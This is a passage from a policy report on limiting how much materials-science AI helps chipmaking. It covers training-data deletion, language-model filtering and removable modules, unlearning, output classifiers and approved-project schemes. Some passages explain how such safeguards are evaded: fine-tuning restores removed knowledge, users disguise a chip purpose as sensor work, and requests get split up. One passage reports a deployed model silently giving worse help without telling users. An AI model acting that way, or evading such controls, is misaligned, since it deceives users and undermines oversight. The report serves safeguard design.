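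Removing all compounds that contain any element from one row of the periodic table did surprisingly little damage. ALIGNN's R² was still between 0.95 and 0.97 whether the row removed was the fourth, fifth or sixth. The fourth row includes gallium, germanium and arsenic, and the sixth includes hafnium. Removing all crystals with a particular symmetry mattered even less, because crystals with different symmetries can have very similar local structures.

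Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were exceptions. Without hydrogen or fluorine compounds in the training data, some predictions were worse than guessing the average. Training on more of the other elements did not reliably help, and in one test the error for hydrogen compounds grew fivefold as the dataset expanded from 10,000 to a million structures. Even so, predictions for oxygen compounds had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, because most of the error was in the same direction. A user with a few correct values could therefore remove much of the error.

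Of the three, fluorine is the most interesting to remove from the training data to keep a model from improving chips, because the model can't easily infer its chemistry from other elements and both etching simulations described above depend on it. But 9 of the 20 battery solvents in SevenNet-Nano's tests also contain fluorine, so removing the fluorine data would make the model worse at a large part of battery chemistry as well as at etching.

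These results have two limits. First, formation energies are easier to predict than the forces needed for a simulation, and a model with a high R² can still make errors that matter when two crystals differ in stability by only a few hundredths of an eV per atom. Second, the models described each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table. A model that instead gives each element an arbitrary label has no basis for predicting the behaviour of an element it wasn't trained on. Removing an element completely from the training data would work much better on such a model, at least until somebody fine-tuned it.

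Physical descriptions can work for models of electrons too. *Advancing Universal Deep Learning for Electronic-Structure Hamiltonian Prediction of Materials* (2025) reports an error of only 0.1 meV on a structure containing neon, an element missing from the model's training data. But this was a single structure, and neon hardly bonds with anything.

An atomistic model can learn much about an element's alloys from a little data on that element. In *Learning Between the Lines*, Soyemi, Barros and colleagues (2026) built a model for alloys of 12 metals, including hafnium. Trained only on pure metals and two-metal alloys, it predicted the energies of four-metal alloys with an average error of 0.06 eV per atom, the same as a model also trained on three-metal alloys. The researchers then added gold to the training data, but only as a pure metal. The new model ranked gold's alloys with the other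 12 metals almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.993. But its average error was 0.21 eV per atom, about nine times its usual error, mostly because it consistently predicted energies that were too high.

So deleting a compound from the training data doesn't stop a model from predicting it if its elements appear elsewhere in the data. Soyemi and colleagues have not yet tested this on covalent materials such as silicon, where bonds have strongly preferred directions. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) offers some evidence on such materials, reporting that models trained on both crystals and molecules predicted rare bonds between silicon, oxygen and hydrogen better on several measures than models trained on either alone. Silicon dioxide films grow by forming and breaking these bonds.

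Researchers who test models on unfamiliar materials often avoid removing an element completely from the training data. *Enabling Domain-Specific Atomistic Models* (2026), for example, kept every material that was the only one to contain a given element, such as zirconium. Such tests show how a model handles compounds it wasn't trained on, but give little evidence of how it would handle a missing element.

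### Deleting silicon, germanium, gallium arsenide and hafnium oxide

A developer could delete the best-known chip materials from the training data. None of these studies removed that particular set, so the effects have to be estimated from similar cases. The effects depend heavily on how much the developer deletes.

| What the developer deletes | Likely effect on solar-cell work | Likely effect on chip work |
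| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the four materials themselves | Less accurate results for silicon and gallium arsenide cells, though the model can infer some of what is missing | Similar loss for the four materials, none for new ones |
| Every configuration containing silicon, germanium, gallium, arsenic or hafnium | Silicon cells and copper indium gallium selenide cells become unreliable; lead perovskites and cadmium telluride remain | Silicon processing becomes unreliable; many new wiring metals and channel materials remain |
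| All of these and every oxide | Most transparent contacts and many other layers are lost as well | Most gate insulators are lost, but so is much of battery and catalyst research |

Silicon would be the greatest loss for solar research, because most solar panels use it to absorb light, as do cells that stack a perovskite on silicon. Among solar cells, germanium and gallium arsenide matter mainly for those on satellites. Hafnium oxide has only a small role in solar cells.

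If the deletion made the energy needed to create a defect wrong by 0.2 eV, the predicted number of defects at 1,000 kelvin would be wrong by a factor of ten, and a solar researcher could no longer tell whether a cell would lose a little of its current or most of it. The researcher would have to go back to DFT or fine-tune the model on new silicon data.

A chip engineer could do the same but has less need to. Researchers have been publishing measurements of the properties of silicon and gallium arsenide for decades. A chipmaker would want an AI system to find materials or processes that aren't yet in use, and the narrowest deletion affects almost none of these. The niobium phosphide films described earlier, for instance, contain none of the deleted elements. When both groups need to repair the model, the calculations cost them about the same, but a large chipmaker can afford them more easily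 than a university solar laboratory can.

Deleting only hafnium oxide would avoid most of the harm to solar research, but it would achieve little because the data would still include zirconium oxide, which is chemically very similar. To stop the model from predicting hafnium oxide's properties from those of similar materials, the developer would also have to delete zirconium oxide and perhaps titanium dioxide, which carries electrons out of many perovskite solar cells.

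## Removing chip knowledge from language models

Text used to train a language model often describes what a material is used for, unlike an atomistic model's training data, so a developer can try to remove chips as a topic. The developer can filter out text about chips before training, confine what the model learns from that text to parts of the network that can be deleted later, or suppress the topic after training. All three methods require someone to label which text is about chips. Researchers have tried these methods on medicine, virology, nuclear physics and hacking, but the experiments described here did not include semiconductors, so their results apply to chips only by analogy.

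### Filtering text before training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. To filter out a topic, the developer labels the documents, discards the ones about that topic and trains on the rest.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology relevant to weapons out of a language model's training data. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They then left out of the main stage of training the 8.42% of training documents that contained at least two of these terms. For a shorter final stage, they also tried having a classifier review the documents that the keyword search flagged. The classifier cleared nearly half of them, so the keywords alone had been removing a lot of harmless text.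 Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training did.

A keyword search for chips would probably remove even more harmless text. *FinFET*, a type of transistor, seldom appears outside chip engineering. But *dopant* and *band gap* appear in many papers on solar cells, and those two terms would be enough to flag a paper.

A document can also mix topics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. In one version, the model could use medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced those tokens with a placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model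 trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

Token filtering could delete the remarks about chip wiring from the niobium phosphide paper, but not the resistivity measurements, which sensor designers need too.

### Confining a topic to removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer who wants one version for the public and another for approved chip researchers has to train two models. AE Studio and Anthropic developed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that produces both versions from a single training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

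Most language models are transformers, which pass a signal through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds smaller blocks, called modules, next to the main one in every layer, with one module for each restricted topic. For an input x, the combined output is

h = E_core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

where E_core is the main block, E₁ and E₂ are modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

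Training on general text updates the general weights. When the text belongs to a restricted topic, the general weights and that topic's module both contribute to the prediction, but the training program updates only the module. What the model learns from that text is therefore stored in the module, which the developer can delete.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains the method that way, but in its main experiment the general weights still changed on about half of the batches of restricted text. Freezing them more often separates the topics better but makes the model worse at the restricted topic, even when that topic's module is on.

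For that experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added 160 million tokens on four restricted topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations.

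After a module was deleted, the model predicted text on that module's topic about as badly as a model trained without such text, and its general performance hardly changed. Further training on a small amount of restricted text restored about as little of that ability as it did after filtering. The filtered models used for comparison required five separate training runs, one for each of five configurations.

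The team also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and removal became more effective as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more topic-specific knowledge. The team trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

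GRAM's biggest advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training text had no labels. Roland and colleagues found that, on the topics meant to be missing, filtered models predicted text as well as a standard model after 85% of its training, while GRAM models did only as well as one after 60%. Once a module has specialised in a topic, unlabelled text on that topic seems to change mainly that module.

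An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a small model for Spanish and then deleted that part. The training data included 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish, but the remaining model predicted Spanish only as well as a model trained normally on about a million.

This could help with chips, because most materials papers aren't labelled by whether they concern chips. But it could also cause over-blocking. An unlabelled paper on the p-n junctions in solar cells resembles a paper on transistors, so the chip module might absorb some of the solar paper's content, and deleting the module would then remove knowledge about solar cells too.

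All of GRAM's results measure next-word prediction, which may not show how well a model would do on a real research problem. Nobody has tested the method on a frontier model, and Anthropic has not used it in any version of Claude. Roland and colleagues also warn that a restricted ability may be impossible to separate cleanly from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

### Suppressing a topic after training

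Unlearning tries to remove knowledge of a topic from a trained model. One common method trains the model further on two collections of documents, one covering the knowledge to remove and the other covering the knowledge to keep. This training aims to make the model's internal signals meaningless when it reads the first collection and leave them unchanged when it reads the second.

The second collection determines what knowledge the method protects. When Rathi and Radford applied it to medicine, they used medical papers for the first collection and old books from Project Gutenberg for the second. To remove a model's knowledge of chips but keep its knowledge of solar cells, a developer would need a large set of solar papers in the second collection, and many of them would describe the same materials as the chip papers in the first.

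Unlearning takes much less computation than training a new model, but it usually hides knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues found that even training on unrelated text reversed the effects of a related method, whereas their models trained on filtered data still lacked the removed knowledge. Further training on the missing topic can reverse any of these methods, though filtering and removable modules withstand more of it than unlearning does. Someone who wanted to restore chip knowledge could train the model on decades of published papers and textbooks.

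### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of biology from models trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, because they contain some biology.

The strict filter removed more biology but damaged the other three subjects more. Even the weak filter left the model worse at them than no filter did. Predictions about culture, history and geography improved slightly, because filtering left more of the fixed amount of training for these subjects. Reserving part of the model for biology, as the researchers had done for Spanish, removed more biology than either filter and damaged the neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. However, it made the model about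 5% less efficient at learning general knowledge.

A developer removing chip knowledge would face the same choice between a weak filter and a strict one. Removing only papers on chip design and manufacturing would leave plenty about semiconductors in papers on solar cells and sensors, but removing those papers too would make the AI system worse at the research it was built for.

Other experiments caused less damage. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but lost only a little knowledge of biology and nothing measurable in other sciences. O'Brien and colleagues' models did no better than chance on one of two tests of weapons-related biology, with no overall loss outside biology. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons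 from the training data of Anthropic models. On a test of harmful knowledge, the models' margin over random guessing fell by a third, and they kept their useful abilities.

The experiment closest to materials science used specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained some models on the amino-acid sequences of proteins, including those from viruses, and others on the same data without the viral proteins. Models got better at predicting the effects of mutations as their size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For viral proteins, the improvement in models trained without viral data was 36% as large as in models trained with it. For other proteins, it was 99% as large.

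The separation was clean on average but very uneven across virus families. The loss was clear only for the retroviruses, and for some other families it was close to zero. Maiwald and colleagues also restored nearly all of the lost performance with modest resources. A developer who removed chip knowledge would have to test transistors, memory and wiring separately, because a low average score could hide a subject that the model still handles well.

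### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments above used fairly small models or gave few details. The Chinese company Moonshot recently removed material about cyberattacks from the training of a much stronger commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. It cut this material from both the text and the practice tasks used in later training, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

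Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a small effect. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81% (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so about five sixths of the improvement over K3 remained after the cuts.

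This was an imperfect test of filtering before training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it could still draw on whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The effect was probably also small because exploiting a software flaw takes general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Improving a chip material likewise takes general skill in materials science.

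Many developers of science AI would also start from an existing model. Pires and colleagues, for example, built their materials agent on Claude Code and had no control over what the underlying model had learned. Only a company that trains its own base model can filter the pretraining text or use GRAM.

### Which chip knowledge could be removed

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Filtering also works better when the topic has its own vocabulary and other subjects don't depend on it. Maiwald and colleagues' models, for instance, hardly needed viral proteins to learn about other proteins. Chip knowledge has some of these features much more than others.

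| Chip knowledge | Could a filter recognise it? | Could a model work it out from what remains? | Who else needs it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit designs and the languages used to write them | Yes, from the file type and syntax | Partly, from logic and other programming languages | Designers of image sensors and control electronics |
| Process integration | Usually, from the names of steps and structures | Rarely, because much of it comes from experiments | Few people outside chipmaking |
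| How a transistor works | Usually, from its vocabulary | Yes | Designers of sensors and power electronics |
| Properties of semiconductors, insulators and metals | Often not, because the same text serves many uses | Often, by calculating them | Almost everyone in materials science |

Knowledge of circuit design is the easiest to remove. Code in the chip-description language VHDL is as recognisable as the Lisp code in the GRAM experiment, and a materials AI has little use for it. Knowledge of process integration also looks fairly easy to separate, though much of it is secret and was never in the training text.

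Material properties are much harder to remove, and they are what a materials AI would mainly contribute to chips. Roland and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, similarly notes that some harmful knowledge may break down into concepts that harmless work needs. The five university presidents made much the same objection about semiconductor courses in 1981.

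GRAM's success with nuclear physics is only weak evidence that semiconductor physics could be separated too. Reactions inside the nucleus involve energies around a million times those of chemical bonds, so someone designing a solar cell can ignore them, but still has to account for how electrons move through a semiconductor.

The developer would also have to create the labels and a test. O'Brien and colleagues could use an existing collection of documents and questions, which had cost more than $200,000 to make and also covered subjects other than biology. Always choosing the longest answer still scored 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team had to remove questions that a model could answer by such tricks. A test for chips would need questions on the removed topic, and others on solar cells, batteries, catalysts and sensors to measure how much the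 removal damaged the model's knowledge of those subjects.

### Working out what was removed

A model that reasons well may be able to derive what it never learned. Even if a developer removed every text that mentions transistors from the training data, the formula for a transistor's current would still follow from physics that solar and battery researchers use.

The gate and the channel form a capacitor. Once the gate voltage passes the threshold, the mobile charge on each unit of the channel's area is

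Q = C · (V_gate − V_threshold)

A voltage V_drain along a channel of length L produces an electric field of V_drain / L, so carriers with mobility μ move at

v = μ · V_drain / L

The current is the charge that passes per second across the channel's width W:

I = W · Q · v = (W/L) · μ · C · (V_gate − V_threshold) · V_drain

The missing piece is the idea of the device itself, which a user can describe in a sentence or two.

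Results that depend on experiments are harder to derive. A model reasoning from the 1996 calculations of gate insulators could easily have preferred zirconium oxide to hafnium oxide, but zirconium oxide later failed in the factory. Filtering is therefore better at keeping knowledge of what went wrong in manufacturing from a model than at keeping device physics from it.

The experiments with small models provide little evidence about derivation, because those models couldn't do much of it. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a removed skill from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a few examples in a user's request. They also see an advantage when a model has to work out an answer at length, because it leaves more written reasoning for a monitor to check than a model that recalls the answer.

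### Knowledge supplied by users and documents

Developers remove weapons knowledge mainly so that a model can't teach it to people who lack it. A chipmaker already knows more about making chips than a model could learn from public text, and wants help finding materials. Its engineers can ask, without mentioning chips, for a metal that conducts well in a 3-nanometre film and survives 400 °C, and the model needs no chip knowledge to answer. Removing chip knowledge would be a greater obstacle to an AI system running a chip research project by itself, because no engineer would be there to translate each problem into a question about materials.

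A model can also get the knowledge it lacks from documents it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding an unlearning method made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But a similar method for chips might also stop a model from using a paper on insulating films for sensors.

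A materials agent with web search can look up papers on transistors, so the developer would have to restrict its search tools and databases as well as its training. That could make the agent worse at its other work, since Pires and colleagues' agent did worse without its specialised sources.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider could also use this to its advantage by training one model without the restricted text, keeping that text in a separate database, and letting the model search the database only for trusted users. For chips, this would give approved researchers much of what a GRAM module offers without a special training method, as long as other users couldn't supply the same documents.

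## Filtering results before release

An output filter checks finished results, so it works the same way however the AI system got its knowledge. It can still catch results from a model that derived transistor physics itself or read about it in a user's documents.

Setting up a filter takes five steps:

1. Define the label. The developer writes down what counts as compute-relevant, using a test such as added contribution.
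2. Build a test set. Experts label a sample of results by hand.
3. Score each result. A program, often a language model, estimates how likely it is to be compute-relevant.
4. Set a threshold. The filter withholds results that score above it and releases the rest.
5. Send doubtful cases to a person.

A filter's precision on the test set is the share of the items it flags that deserve the flag, and its recall is the share of items deserving a flag that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The classifier in *Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models* (2026) shows this trade-off. One version judged each paper seven times and took a majority vote. It had 100% precision but found only 12% of the relevant papers. The version with the highest recall found 72%, with a precision of a little over 60%.

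### A classifier for chip papers

The closest published test of such a filter comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier for papers on chip design and fabrication. A Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a paper's title and abstract and writes a one-sentence summary of its motivation, problem and methods. Given a second prompt, the model then labels the summary as relevant to chips, to the development of language models, or to neither. On a random sample that the researchers labelled by hand, the chip label had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.73. The classifier gave the chip label to 1,198,381 papers published since 2010.

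The second prompt uses only the summary, so the label depends heavily on the paper's stated motivation. If Fuller's doping method had been written up as solar research, a summary would probably have mentioned only solar cells. Scientists publishing papers have no reason to hide a connection to chips, but users of a restricted AI system might.

The label also covers a lot of general materials science. According to ETO's *The state of global chip research*, the ten most-cited "chip" papers from 2018 to 2023 include several on graphene and MXenes (sheets of metal carbides or nitrides a few atoms thick) and others on magnetic transition metals. Battery and sensor researchers study many of the same materials. Withholding these papers would be correct by CSET's label, so they aren't counted as over-blocking in the precision of 0.86, but many of them probably would be by the added-contribution test.

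The number of papers with the label has also fallen sharply. ETO's article counted about 475,000 chip papers for 2018 to 2023, but the country figures ETO now publishes imply fewer than 100,000 for 2019 to 2024. Moving the period by one year can't explain most of that drop, so either the underlying data or the way ETO applies the label must have changed.

CSET's test is two years old, but ETO's *Documentation* still lists Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model that assigns the label. CSET (2026) has received $2 million from Google.org to evaluate and adopt newer language-model methods for mapping research. Results on other labels suggest that a better model would solve only part of the problem. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), the best models identified review articles with about 93% precision and 91% recall. These models also date from 2024, so their higher scores probably reflect an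 easier label. A newer model in the same comparison had a recall of only 81%.

Sorting papers by purpose is harder. In *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five language models to assign 236 papers on porous crystals to 16 research areas, such as catalysis or sensing. The models' labels matched human labels 72% to 80% of the time. Labels from a keyword search matched only 48% of the time, mainly because the search misclassified papers that described a structure and mentioned a use in passing.

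### What the errors mean for 1,000 results

Suppose a materials AI produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are compute-relevant. The base rate, the share of results that are compute-relevant before filtering, is then 10%. The true rate would depend on what users ask for. Suppose also that CSET's classifier works as well on these results as it did on papers, and that 10% of its test papers were about chips.

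With a recall of 0.73, the filter catches 73 of the 100 compute-relevant results and misses 27. With a precision of 0.86, it flags 73 / 0.86 ≈ 85 results in total, so it wrongly withholds about 12 of the 900 unrelated ones.

Over-blocking is low, but more than a quarter of the compute-relevant results get through. A developer who wants to catch 99% of them has to lower the threshold. To estimate what that costs, assume that the scores of compute-relevant results follow a normal curve, and that the scores of unrelated results follow another with the same spread but a lower average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

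d = z(recall) + z(1 − false-positive rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it, and the false-positive rate is the share of unrelated results that the filter withholds. That rate is 12 / 900, or 1.3%, so

d ≈ 0.61 + 2.22 = 2.83

To catch 99% of the compute-relevant results, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations below their average score. That is only about 0.5 standard deviations above the average score of the unrelated results, and 31% of a normal curve lies above that point. The filter would therefore withhold about 275 of the 900 unrelated results.

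| Recall | Compute-relevant results missed | Unrelated results withheld | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73% | 27 | 12 | 86% |
| 90% | 10 | 54 | 62% |
| 95% | 5 | 106 | 47% |
| 99% | 1 | 275 | 26% |

Going from 95% to 99% catches four more compute-relevant results and withholds about 170 more unrelated ones.

The assumption about normal curves matters most at high recall. A few compute-relevant results may look exactly like ordinary solar or sensor research, as the invented sensor film did. Their scores would be far lower than a normal curve predicts, and the threshold would have to fall further to catch them. The true figure for 99% recall could then be well above 275.

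The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Unrelated results withheld at the original threshold | Unrelated results withheld at 99% recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 12 of 900 | 275 of 900 |
| 1% of the system's results are compute-relevant | 13 of 990 | 303 of 990 |
| 30% of the system's results are compute-relevant | 9 of 700 | 214 of 700 |
| 1% of the test papers were about chips | 1 of 900 | 84 of 900 |
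| Half of the test papers were about chips | 107 of 900 | 633 of 900 |
| The filter does as well as the best review-article classifiers | 7 of 900 | 66 of 900 |

The share of the system's results that are compute-relevant hardly affects how many unrelated results the filter withholds, but it does affect how many relevant ones it catches. If only 1% of results are compute-relevant, a filter with 99% recall wrongly withholds about 30 results for each relevant one it catches.

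The share of chip papers in the test set matters much more, because precision depends on it. Aiken and colleagues don't report that share. If the test set was a random sample of all research, the share would be well below 10%, which would make 275 too pessimistic. But such a sample would also include many papers on subjects like surgery or economics, which a classifier is unlikely to mistake for chip research. Nearly everything a materials AI produces looks somewhat like chip research, so the filter would make more mistakes on it. These effects work in opposite directions, and only a test on the system's own results could show which is larger.

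That test would take a lot of expert time. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 99%, a developer needs about 300 compute-relevant examples, and the filter must catch every one. If 10% of results are compute-relevant, experts would have to label about 3,000 random results to find that many. Labelling Chen and colleagues' 236 papers by hand took about 8 hours, or two minutes each. At that speed, the experts would need about 100 hours. If only 1% of results are compute-relevant, they would need about 1,000 hours.

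The experts also have to agree on what should get the label. For a different classifier, which identifies AI safety research, ETO had a second group of researchers relabel 256 papers, and the two groups agreed on only 75% of them. If experts disagreed that often about chips, a measured recall of 99% would mean little, because the figure could be very different with another group's labels.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

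Human review can reduce over-blocking without giving up much recall. The developer sets two thresholds. The filter withholds results that score above the higher threshold and releases those that score below the lower one, and a reviewer decides on the rest.

In the example of 1,000 results, the developer could use the original threshold as the higher one and the threshold for 99% recall as the lower one. The reviewer would check the roughly 290 results between them, 26 of which are compute-relevant. If the reviewer judged 90% of each kind correctly, the process would miss about 4 compute-relevant results and wrongly withhold about 38 unrelated ones. If the reviewer judged only 75% correctly, it would miss about 8 and wrongly withhold about 78. A filter with 99% recall and no reviewer misses 1 and wrongly withholds 275.

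At two minutes each, reviewing 290 results takes about ten hours, which is manageable for a system that writes a few research reports a day. But if an agent screens 100,000 crystals, about 29,000 results need review, which is roughly six months of full-time work for one person. Two minutes is also optimistic. It was enough to sort papers by topic, but it would rarely be enough to decide what a result adds to a chipmaker's abilities.

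Reviewers can make better decisions if they see a project's results together instead of one at a time. Checking each result separately will also miss cases where permitted results add up to one that the filter would have withheld.

### Filters already in use

Anthropic already runs a filter with a similar purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models, including "ML accelerator design" (designing chips that run AI). *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from the company's documentation. The company was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, according to another passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*.

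At first the model gave worse help without notifying the user. Researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic promised to make the restriction visible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that flagged requests now go to a less capable model and the user sees a notice. The filter also checks everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a developer applied the same design to a materials agent, one paper on transistors in its search results could interrupt a solar project.

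Fortune (2026) reported that the company estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure includes all affected requests, not only those affected by mistake, and it comes from a general assistant, most of whose users don't work on chips. Users whose work was closer to the restricted subject noticed it more. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the model was degrading its work on running AI models on graphics chips, according to The Next Web (2026).

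Anthropic's biology filter is a better guide to how much usefulness a materials AI would lose to a filter, because it restricts part of a science that many users work in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how the system switched to a weaker model when a journalist asked "What is protein?" In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests.

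Most of the benefit went to people with health questions or students learning biology. Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research, because the filter continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. A chip filter could develop the same way. Better rules would quickly clear a student's question about band gaps, but researchers who work on thin films or defects would still run into the filter.

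A filter for nuclear physics, which also has peaceful and restricted uses, appears to do much better. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier that separates conversations about nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. In a test on synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

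Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at just over 300, so only about 80 were harmless. A filter that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate of almost 4%. If 100 of every 100,000 real conversations were concerning, a filter with that rate would catch 95 of them and raise about 3,700 false alarms. The actual rate may be much lower, and Anthropic reports that the classifier worked well in use, although it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second automated step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

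### Results that don't mention a use

All of these filters work on text, which is the easiest output to check because people usually write down what their work is for. Nothing in a crystal structure, a force or a diffusion constant shows what it will be used for.

Suppose an atomistic model predicts that copper has a diffusion coefficient, D, of 10⁻²² square centimetres per second in a certain nitride. The copper would spread about 2 nanometres in ten years, by the √(Dt) rule. A chipmaker might want that nitride as a barrier around copper wiring, and a battery researcher might want it as a coating for the copper foil that collects current in most lithium-ion cells. The filter would be checking the same atoms and number in both cases.

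The filter also cannot rely on the paper in which a structure first appeared. Chen and colleagues used their agent to screen 64,071 crystals for capturing carbon dioxide from damp exhaust gas. In simulations, the crystal that gave the purest carbon dioxide came from a study of luminescent materials, and the one that captured it at the lowest cost came from a study of magnetism. A filter meant to withhold carbon-capture materials would have released both if it had sorted structures by source. Only 1% of the structures whose origins the agent classified came from research on capturing or separating carbon dioxide.

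A simulation sometimes reveals more about a user's purpose than a single result does. If fluorine-containing fragments repeatedly strike silicon dioxide at hundreds of electronvolts, the user is almost certainly studying etching, and a filter could recognise the pattern. But a user who only wants training data for a smaller model can send the provider the arrangements of atoms in any order, mixed with unrelated ones, and later use that model to run the etching simulation on their own computer.

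### Why chemical safety is easier to check

Filters for dangerous chemicals can check molecular structures because the danger lies mainly in the molecule. Sarin is a nerve agent whatever the user says it is for, and governments and international bodies publish lists of dangerous substances. *Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes SciGuard, a system that uses these lists. It places a language model, GPT-4, between the user and a set of chemistry tools. For each request, SciGuard looks up the substance in hazard databases, consults the relevant regulations and can run further models, such as toxicity predictors. It then answers, asks for confirmation or refuses.

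The lookup helps when a user doesn't name the substance. GPT-4 alone gave instructions for making an explosive when the request identified it only by a text code for its structure, but a database can match the code to a known hazard. He and colleagues tested SciGuard on 432 malicious requests in chemistry and biology, some of which used such codes. SciGuard's answers averaged 4.86 on a safety scale from 1 to 5 (safest), compared with 4.21 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 also graded the answers, but its scores correlated fairly well with those of three human judges on a sample of 60. SciGuard could still give useful answers to harmless questions.

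A list of known chip materials would be much less useful, because the discoveries a developer most wants to withhold are new and wouldn't be on it.

Chemists can partly solve this problem by predicting whether a new molecule is toxic. When He and colleagues used a public toxicity predictor to rank chemicals, some kinds of hazardous substance appeared in the top 5% up to 22 times as often as in a random selection. The equivalent for chips would be to predict every new crystal's properties and apply the threshold test, with a separate threshold for each job a material can do in a chip. Ten thresholds that each independently flagged 2% of unrelated crystals would together flag 18% of them. They would still miss a conductor like niobium phosphide unless one covered very thin films.

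SciGuard's main weakness would matter more for chips than for dangerous chemicals. He et al. acknowledge that it relies on what users say in their requests, which may not be true, and that they didn't design it to withstand deliberate attempts to trick the language model. Someone who lies about why they want sarin still has to identify the molecule, which will match an entry in the database. But a chipmaker looking for a new wiring metal can ask for a sensor electrode instead, and neither the request nor the resulting crystal will match anything on a list.

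## Limiting the system to approved projects and users

A developer can decide in advance which projects the system will work on and who will receive the results. For example, a solar company would describe the cell it wants to improve, and once the developer approved the project, the company would receive the results. This saves a lot of reviewing, because the developer makes one decision at the start of each project instead of one for every doubtful result.

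### Forbidden topics and approved projects

The developer can either forbid listed topics and allow everything else, or approve listed projects and exclude everything else. The choice matters most for proposals that nobody can classify with confidence. Suppose reviewers look at 100 proposed projects and are sure that 60 have no bearing on chips and that 10 do, but can't decide about the other 30. With a list of forbidden topics, the developer has to show that a project would help chipmakers before turning it away, so 90 go ahead. With a list of approved projects, applicants have to show that their projects wouldn't help chipmakers, so only 60 go ahead.

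No applicant can prove that a material will never be useful in a chip. A workable rule would require applicants only to state which product the project should improve, who will receive the results, and what that product needs from a material that a chip does not.

The US government has a list of approved subjects for its Genesis Mission, which gives researchers a shared platform of federal data, supercomputers and AI. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directed the Energy Secretary to propose at least 20 challenges for the list, and directed federal agencies to use the platform for research that fits the final version. It also calls for strict vetting of users and standard agreements on sharing data and models.

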